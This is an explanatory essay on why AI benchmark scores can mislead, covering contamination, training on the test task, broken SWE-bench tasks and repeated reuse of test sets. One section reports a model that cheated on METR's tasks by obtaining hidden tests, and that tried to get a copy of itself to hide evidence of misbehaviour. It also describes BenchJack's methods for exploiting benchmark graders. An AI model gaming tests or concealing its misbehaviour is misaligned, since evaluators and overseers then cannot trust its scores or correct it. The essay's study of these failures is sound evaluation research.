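Equal preparation can even improve comparisons. Suppose the original 5-point spread came entirely from some models' failure to follow the answer format. If all the developers teach the format thoroughly, the spread falls to zero and a 10-point lead predicts 10 points of capability. Li and colleagues had this kind of problem with BBH. Once their model had learned to stop after its answer, its score reflected its reasoning more accurately.

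The assumption that capability and test-specific skill are independent also matters. It may not hold, because developers with weaker models may have more reason to prepare for the test. If capability and test-specific skill had a correlation of −0.5 and standard deviations of 10 and 20 respectively, a lead in score would predict no difference in capability.

For the same reason, tests that track progress well are often easy to coach for. Neal points out that to compare this year's pupils with last year's, examiners need prior information about at least some of the questions, which they can get by repeating old ones. The features that make scores comparable when the stakes are low encourage coaching once schools are held accountable for the results.

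### High scores without doing the task

At the extreme, a model can earn its entire score without the capability being tested. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, such as repairing software. A program checks the result, and an agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. In some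 attempts it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under that rule. Under the most generous rule, it can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

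None of the three rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks legitimately, and counting it as success overrates the model if it could not. If METR caught all the cheating, the figure without cheating should lie between the figures those two rules give, which differ by more than a factor of twenty.

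Harding and Sharadin's account of capability seems to support discarding the attempts in which a model cheats, since it isn't trying to do the task. But if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, the remaining attempts will make it look more capable than it is. In this case, discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

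The case involves one model and one set of tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the benchmarks instead. It introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of getting high scores without doing the tasks. The agent first works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then looks for eight common kinds of flaw, and finally writes an exploit and tests it. To keep the results realistic, an exploit had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

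In May 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that BenchJack had found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws were in the benchmarks' general design. For example, some benchmarks let the agent work in the same environment as the scoring program, and some accepted results that the agent could alter.

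The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. After the first round, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four were already better designed, including stronger separation between the agent and the grading. After up to three rounds, their exploitable share fell from near 100% to under 10%. On two of them, BenchJack could no longer find any exploits, though this doesn't prove there are none. Benchmarks with more basic flaws would need a redesign.

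The audit shows that such scores are possible, but not how often models get them this way, because BenchJack had instructions to look for exploits and an ordinary model under test does not. Wang and colleagues cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from existing solutions in the projects' records. Without those answers the score would be about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those problems by itself.

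A model can develop this kind of test-specific skill even if its developer never trained it on the benchmark and doesn't know the flaw exists, so keeping the questions secret would not prevent it.

### The cheapest way to a higher score

The opposing view is that developers produce capability by optimising for a broad, hard test. Pretraining is good evidence for this. The loss is a score on an enormous and varied test, and pretraining, which consists entirely of optimising that score, gave models most of their general knowledge. If pressure on a measure always ruined it, pretraining should have produced models that were good at lowering the loss and useless for anything else.

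Training models to predict text improved their capabilities because a model can't get far at prediction without them. It can memorise some passages, but most of the text is too varied for that, and learning grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning helps it predict far more. The opposing view is right when improving the capability is the easiest way to raise the score. Wang and colleagues rely on the same idea when they cite evidence that agents settle on the easiest path to a high score, whether that means solving the task or exploiting the test.

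The easiest way to raise a score depends on who or what is doing the optimising. A developer weighs money, staff time and the risk of embarrassment. In training, the easiest improvements are those that small changes to the weights can produce. A scrupulous developer can therefore still end up with a model that takes shortcuts. Nobody set out to teach BERT its rule about shared words, but the rule was easy to learn and worked on the test.

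The easiest way to raise a score can also change during training. Suppose a model can gain eight points on a mathematics test by learning the answer format, which takes a few hundred examples. Its first eight points may come from that, and further gains may then have to come from better mathematics. In that case, a twenty-point rise would include eight points of inflation and twelve of real improvement.

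Breadth helps because a shortcut that works on one kind of question adds little to the score on a test with a hundred kinds. But the questions also need to be marked in ways that don't share a weakness. If one flaw in the marking affects every task, adding tasks makes the test more work to solve honestly without making it harder to exploit. NetArena, one of the benchmarks in the BenchJack audit, has 5,030 tasks, and the exploit still achieved a near-perfect score.

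Making problems harder has a similar drawback. A hard problem is less likely to be solved by a lucky guess, but it also takes more work to solve honestly, while fooling the marking program may take no more work than before. Moving to longer and harder tasks may therefore increase the incentive to cheat. METR's loss of data on several long tasks is consistent with this, though METR did not publish cheating rates by task length.

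Repairing a benchmark makes exploits less worthwhile. Penalising a model for cheating during training should too, but the penalty applies only to detected cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by doing the tasks honestly or by hiding its cheating. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

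## Training on test questions and on test tasks

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by repeating the answers. If it was trained instead on other questions of the same kind, it still has to work out the answers, though it has the advantage of having learned what sort of answer earns a mark.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a second practice, training on the test task. Developers who do this use knowledge of the kind of task in a test to choose training data, without using the test items themselves.

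A developer who leaves GSM8K's test problems in the pretraining text has contaminated the model, even if by accident, while one who adds half a million other word problems with worked solutions has trained it on the test task. Li and colleagues trained on the test task when they chose exercises based on their model's mistakes. Researchers agree that test items should never appear in the training data, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

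Training on test questions can overlap with training on the test task, for example when a training exercise is a test question with the names and numbers changed. But a model trained on the test questions may fail if the questions change, while a model trained on the test task should score equally well on new questions in the same format.

### How to tell whether a model has seen a test

The direct way to find contamination is to search the training data, but most developers keep theirs secret. Outsiders therefore have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

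Evaluators can ask the model to reproduce a test item. If it recites a long passage exactly, it has almost certainly seen the passage, since the chance of guessing every word is tiny. A failure to recite is much weaker evidence, because training on a solution may make a model more likely to answer correctly even if it can't repeat the solution. Recitation also doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the score.

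A second method is to write new questthat match the old ones in difficulty and compare models' scores on the two sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, a 2024 paper from the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched this set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

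Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. But the relationship was loose, so memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the drops. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so they had some real skill as well as remembered answers.

The third method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ended, since the model can't have trained on the later ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two such studies, by Roberts and colleagues (2023) and by Li and Flanigan (2024), which found that models often do better on datasets that were public during their training. However, the newer questions may be harder. Investigators can check this by giving both sets to a model whose training data ended later. If that model scores equally well on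 both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, although the later model may have trained on both sets.

New questions in the same format can expose contamination but not training on the test task. A model trained on half a million word problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, with almost no gap between its two scores.

### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is harder to isolate when the test itself has faults. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for repairing software, was both contaminated and faulty. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a corrected version of SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Each problem comes from one of twelve public Python projects. The model gets a description of a real bug and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix it. Tests that the model can't see then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. For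 the corrected version, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, describes the company's investigation of the slowdown.

Its engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the descriptions of 59.4% of them:

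- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct repair doesn't need. One problem's tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A repair that works perfectly but uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One problem describes a single mathematical fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
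- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to these difficult problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The number of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the ones that o3 solved consistently. If o3 had solved a problem consistently because it had memorised the function name that an unfair test requires, the audit would have missed that problem.

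The company also looked for contamination because its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project involved, had introduced such a setting around version 4.1. This suggests that the model had learned about the change from Django's release notes, which contain part of the answer even though they aren't part of the benchmark.

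OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem in the set. It gave GPT-5 each problem's description, original repair and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different approaches. One model graded how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of descriptions for at least some problems. Gemini's case is especially convincing because it produced the new code and the line numbers of the change from a prompt that contained only the problem's identifier.

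Unfair tests lower the score, while memorisation raises it. A model that solved every sound problem but none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%, so unfair tests could explain most of the slowdown near 80% without any limit on what the models can do. Memorisation can lift a model above 84%, because a model that remembers the original repair also remembers the name the test requires. On a faulty problem, the test may then mostly measure memory.

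OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memorisation added. The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month gain in the best score. But that share doesn't measure the effect of memorisation, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed what some of those tests required, and memory may have helped it on problems with fair tests. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. Its evidence is a reason to distrust small differences between scores around 80%, but it doesn't show that memorisation produced the earlier, much larger gains.

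The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might benefit from discrediting a benchmark that makes its rivals look good. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model, and the unfair tests are public, so others can check them.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI questioned models in February, it found some contamination on this benchmark too, but it was rarer and less severe, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

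The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

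Most of the faults make the benchmark too hard. Some tests require unnecessary details, and some descriptions leave out requirements or are misleading. Other tests check too little, so incomplete repairs pass and the score is too high. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this last fault more often than any other option, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the best model sometimes met requirements that it should not have been able to infer. Its score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of those passes, which leaves at least 36 on tasks with other faults. The same calculation with the agents' figures leaves at least 26. These numbers are rough because a task can have several faults. The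 model may have guessed the requirements, remembered them or found them somewhere.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. IQuest-Coder-V1 did the same on SWE-bench. Such copying requires neither a memorized answer nor a faulty test, because the solution is available while the model works.

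Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise, either. They were there from the start, and even if the first model had failed all 249 and the last had passed them all, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from tasks that the engineers did not judge broken. Some of that gain may come from copying or memorisation, and some from training on the test task, but much of it could be real progress. The faults are a bigger problem for claims about how capable a model is than for claims about how much models have improved, since a perfect programmer with no inside information might score only 70%.

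### Two generations of models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of an apparent improvement came from training on the test task. They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, trained between 2021 and mid-2024. They split the models at November 2023, about when developers began to report practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests. Some developers mixed example instructions and responses into the pretraining text, and others rewrote parts of it as questions and answers. Google and Meta used an evaluation loop to choose the mixture of pretraining text for Gemma and Llama 3, checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

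The researchers used two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. A fair comparison has to allow for computation, since models that use more of it in pretraining generally score higher. They fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. More computation doesn't raise accuracy until log C reaches the threshold c_e, after which accuracy rises linearly with log C, with slope α. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones that used the same computation.

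The newer models' lead over the older ones was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional material, going through it three times. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the lead fell to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from chance.

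This added very little to the models' earlier training. Pythia, one of the older model families, was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Three passes through the multiple-choice questions add about 90 million, or 0.03%.

The researchers also recreated the gap deliberately by training some of the older models on the practice material for one pass. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without that training, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. When the researchers then trained both groups further on practice material, the difference almost disappeared.

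Contamination might also have explained the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). These normally use cloze evaluation, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each possible answer, without showing it the options. The researchers also presented the same questions in the style of MMLU, where the model sees the options and chooses one.

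| Test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after equal practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | not reported |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | not reported |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions are the same in both formats, so if the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both. But when the researchers converted MMLU to the cloze format, which has no list of answers to choose from, the newer models' lead fell below one point. Their advantage therefore came mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions and not from knowing more. Memorising only the letters of the correct answers would also help in just one format, but it would not explain why the older models caught up after practising on other questions.

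### Whether practice taught the format or the subject

For MMLU, then, most of the newer models' lead was test-specific skill. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems surely teaches a model how to lay out its answer, but it could also teach mathematics. The gap would also have closed if the newer models were ahead because they had learned more mathematics from better data, and the practice then taught the older models the same things. The experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of training can remove the lead, but not that the newer models were no better at mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have no cloze version of GSM8K that would help to separate the two explanations.

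The researchers' causal conclusion also depends on assumptions, which they state. Because nobody can observe how much a model has already trained on a test task, they have to assume that further training on it eventually stops helping, and that they gave every model enough to reach that point. They also assume that training on the task after pretraining works like mixing similar material into pretraining. To check that their settings hadn't favoured the older models, they searched for the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older models' settings alone. The gap on MMLU was still only about half a point.

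On five harder benchmarks, the same practice had mixed results. The newer models' lead almost vanished on GPQA (difficult science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had chosen both partly because it thought they were free of contamination, but new questions do not prevent training on the test task. The lead shrank less on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it fell from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest problems in MATH, where it fell from 1.6 to 1.3.

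The practice material may have suited these tests less well. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers reduced MMLU Pro to four options, the newer models' lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. Another possibility is that the newer models really were somewhat better at the harder material.

Giving the models equal practice also changed how they ranked individually. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places. After equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of pretraining compute was between a fifth and a sixth as large as before.

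This finding concerns only progress per unit of training computation. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which used similar computation in training but has almost nine times as many weights. The smaller model takes much less computation to run, so users benefit even if training has hardly become more efficient. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the more recent progress has the same cause.

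### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call a capability emergent when small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. On MMLU, the older models score about 25%, the same as guessing, until they reach roughly 10²² operations of pretraining, after which their scores climb.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this threshold, c_e in their equation, moves as models practise the task. After 64,000 practice questions, accuracy on MMLU started to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, around a twentieth of the amount needed before practice. It is as if the capability had first appeared in Pythia 410M instead of Pythia 6.9B, a model 17 times larger. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy after practice, up from 63% before. Results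 on GSM8K were similar.

At least part of the jump in MMLU scores seems to come from models learning from ordinary text how to handle multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier attributed apparent emergence to the choice of metric. If an answer counts only as right or wrong, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score moves. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives credit for putting more probability on the right answer. In the cloze format, progress was smoother even with ordinary accuracy.

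Because so little extra training was enough, Harding and Sharadin's reasoning suggests that the small Pythia models had some of the knowledge tested by MMLU before they could show it in that format. This inference is weaker for GSM8K, where the practice was much longer and taught relevant skills.

### Ranking models after equal preparation

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, giving every model the same preparation should make different tests agree more. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models from six families, all with 14 billion weights or fewer. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and each had at least 1,000 training examples separate from its test questions.

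For every pairing of a model and a benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training examples for five passes. They did this at three learning rates, picked the best version using separate validation questions, and then tested it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They also tested each original model without fine-tuning.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Without preparation, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With preparation, it was 0.76, or about 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had agreed only moderately without preparation, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 with preparation.

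Zhang and colleagues interpret the prepared score as a measure of *model potential*, meaning the performance a model can reach after adaptation to a task. They found that a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in prepared scores, compared with 70% for unprepared scores. Models pretrained with more computation tended to score higher on this factor.

To test whether the fine-tuning itself creates the agreement, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models before any fine-tuning. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on articles and posts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the fine-tuning seems to reveal differences that were already there. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average τ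 was only 0.51.

But agreement between tests doesn't make them valid, because they can all share the same error. Agreement can also hide real differences between models. Suppose one developer has focused on mathematics and another on medicine. The first developer's released model may be better at mathematics and the second's at medicine, in which case a mathematics benchmark and a medical benchmark that rank them differently are both right. If an evaluator trains both models in both subjects before testing them, the difference may disappear and the benchmarks will then agree, but a customer choosing between the released models loses useful information. The higher agreement is evidence of better measurement only to the extent that the differences that training removed were in test-specific skill or were irrelevant to the decision.

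### What the prepared score can and cannot show

By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a model prepared this way is a different model from the one its developer released, so its score doesn't measure the original. If a released model scores 30 on a test and its prepared version scores 70, someone who uses the released model still gets the performance that scored 30.

Different scores are therefore useful for different claims:

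| Claim | Most useful score | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | The released model's score on new, sound questions | Skill with the format can still raise it |
| Rank among models to use as released | Scores of the released models on new, sound questions | Developers may have prepared their models unequally |
| Rank among models to train further | Scores after equal preparation | The later training may differ from the preparation |
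| Progress in pretraining for a given amount of computation | Scores after equal preparation | The preparation may teach real skills that newer models already had |
| Performance outside the test, as released | The released model's results on the actual work | A benchmark may leave out important parts of that work |
| Performance outside the test, after adaptation | Ranks after equal preparation | They predict which model will do better, not how well it will do |

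Zhang and colleagues accept that the two kinds of score serve different purposes. In a 2025 version of their paper, they recommended making equal preparation a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they present it as a complement to testing models as they are. Equal preparation suits a company that plans to train an open model on its own documents, or a developer who has to choose a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and will train it further anyway.

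The method has practical drawbacks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and 400 for the tests. Many benchmarks no longer come with training examples. If a developer has trained its model on private material for some task, an evaluator without similar material may be unable to bring other models up to the same level. With the usual settings, fine-tuning also made several of the newer models worse, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to lower the learning rate.

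An evaluator can apply the method to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, only if the developer offers a way to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not easily allow this, and they argue that the fault lies with the providers. Checking for contamination requires much less access. OpenAI could question Anthropic's and Google's models without seeing their weights, and anyone who can prompt a closed model can test it on new questions. Outsiders can therefore often find out whether a closed model has memorised a test, but usually not how its score would compare with other models' scores if all of them had been equally prepared for the test.

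## Choosing models by their test scores

A test can lose validity even if neither its questions nor similar ones enter the training data. Suppose a developer scores many candidate models on one test and keeps the best. The developer learns a little about the test from every score, so choices based on those scores will partly fit chance features of the test, such as which questions it includes. Choosing among models or methods by repeatedly scoring them on the same test is called adaptive reuse.

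### The best of 27 equally good models

Imagine that a developer trains 27 variants of a model, and that each would solve exactly half of all problems of some kind. The test is a random sample of 500 such problems. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variants will therefore score between 47.8% and 52.2%. If their luck is independent, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be two standard errors above the true level, at about 54.5%. A developer who publishes that score claims 4.5 points of capability that the model doesn't have.

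Testing the winning variant on new problems removes this bias. The variant came first because the original 500 problems happened to suit it, but the developer's choice can't have depended on problems nobody had used yet. Its expected score on 500 new problems is therefore 50%. The new score will still be a couple of points off, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Testing more variants increases the bias only slowly. The best of 1,000 equally good variants would score about 57%. Variants of one model also tend to solve the same problems, so they share much of their chance error, and the shared part gives none of them an advantage. If the correlation between their chance errors is 0.75, the bias with 27 variants falls by half, to about 2.2 points.

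Variants usually differ in real ability as well. Suppose their true levels have a standard deviation of 2 points around an average of 50%. The scores then have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 variants should get about 56%. On average, 2.7 of the 6 points above 50% come from real ability and 3.3 from luck. The developer was right to keep this variant, but it should score only about 52.7% on a fresh test.

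### How often developers score their models

In June 2026, Ai2, a research institute that releases its models openly, published a tool for testing models during development. *olmo-eval* (2026) describes a routine in which the developer runs the benchmarks on a new checkpoint after every change to the model's data, architecture or training settings, and after every increase in scale. A project with hundreds of changes produces hundreds of rounds of scores. Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, estimates that large developers try to improve on about 50 tests. When they release a model, they report scores on some of the public tests, but don't disclose which of those they used to make decisions.

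Scores also change when a developer runs the same test on the same model again, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. While working on Ai2's Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues measured this noise by testing 14 models three times each. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, 0.88 on IFEval (a test of following instructions) and 0.22 on MMLU. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between the scores two companies announce as noise.

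Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise between runs, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. On the 2024 AIME, with scores averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the standard deviation between runs was 0.54 points. But the contest has thirty problems, so for a model that scores 50%, the choice of problems could add a standard error of up to 9 points. A developer who chooses checkpoints by their averaged AIME scores will pick the same one nearly every time, but a different checkpoint may be better on other problems.

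Ai2's tool reports a standard error with each score and the smallest difference it can reliably distinguish from noise. It also compares two checkpoints question by question. Suppose both get the same result on 450 of 500 questions, and of the other 50, the new checkpoint gets 30 right and the old one gets 20. The new checkpoint leads by 2 points. Because both answered the same questions, the standard error of that lead is about 1.4 points, compared with about 3.2 if they had answered separate sets. Comparing checkpoints this way makes each decision more reliable, but a long series of decisions can still overfit to those 500 questions.

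### Why adaptive choices use up a test faster

The statistical theory starts with a holdout, which is a set of test data that the developer keeps out of training. The standard guarantee for a holdout assumes that the developer settled on the models before seeing any results from it. For *k* such models and *n* test items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε satisfies

$$P(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

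With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, this bound puts a single model's score within 1.4 points of its true level. With a thousand models, all the scores are within 2.3 points of their true levels, and with a million they are within 3.0. A developer can therefore use one holdout to compare very many models, as long as the list of models was fixed in advance.

The guarantee fails if the choice of the next model depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly it can fail by describing an attack on a competition leaderboard. The task is to label items 0 or 1, and the attacker knows nothing about the correct labels. The attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. Each kept list matches the correct labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages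 into a larger one.

Adapting to earlier test scores can inflate a score more than picking the best of many models fixed in advance. By a rough calculation with 4,000 hidden labels, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 52.6%. The majority vote built from those lists would score about 61%, though its accuracy on other items would still be 50%. In general, the error for *k* models fixed in advance and *n* test items grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*), while *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives √(*k*/*n*) as the bias that a simple adaptive strategy can produce. A thousandfold increase in *k* multiplies √(*k*/*n*) by about 32.

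Choosing models by their test scores can inflate those scores even when nobody is trying to exploit the test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common procedure. They generated 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the items for training and kept the other half as a holdout. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the training half, then checked whether the relation also appeared in the holdout. A simple classifier built from the best 500 attributes scored over 63% on the holdout. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, the chance correlations that made them look useful also raised the final score.

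The obvious remedy is to use each test set only once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an ideal in which the test set stays in a vault until the analysis is over. Few developers could create a new test set for every decision, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse one safely.

Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. If a model's accuracy on the holdout is close to its accuracy on the training data, the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout accuracy with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

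Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard stores each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the participant sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score again. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes, so the scores reveal little about the hidden answers. The largest error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

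A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also devised a version that calculates the margin from the data. It compares each new submission with the previous best on every test item and reports an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference. This is a lenient significance test, and they call their use of it heuristic. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

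The Ladder works less well if a participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Developers who study each of their models' answers, as Ai2's tool allows, also see far more than the Ladder would show them. Question-by-question results help diagnose a model's weaknesses, but a developer who uses them for this needs other questions for the final score.

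### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By this theory, the most popular benchmarks in machine learning should have become useless years ago. Researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets from the original image sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labelling images, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran models from the whole decade on these sets.

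| Test and model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a method older than deep networks | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
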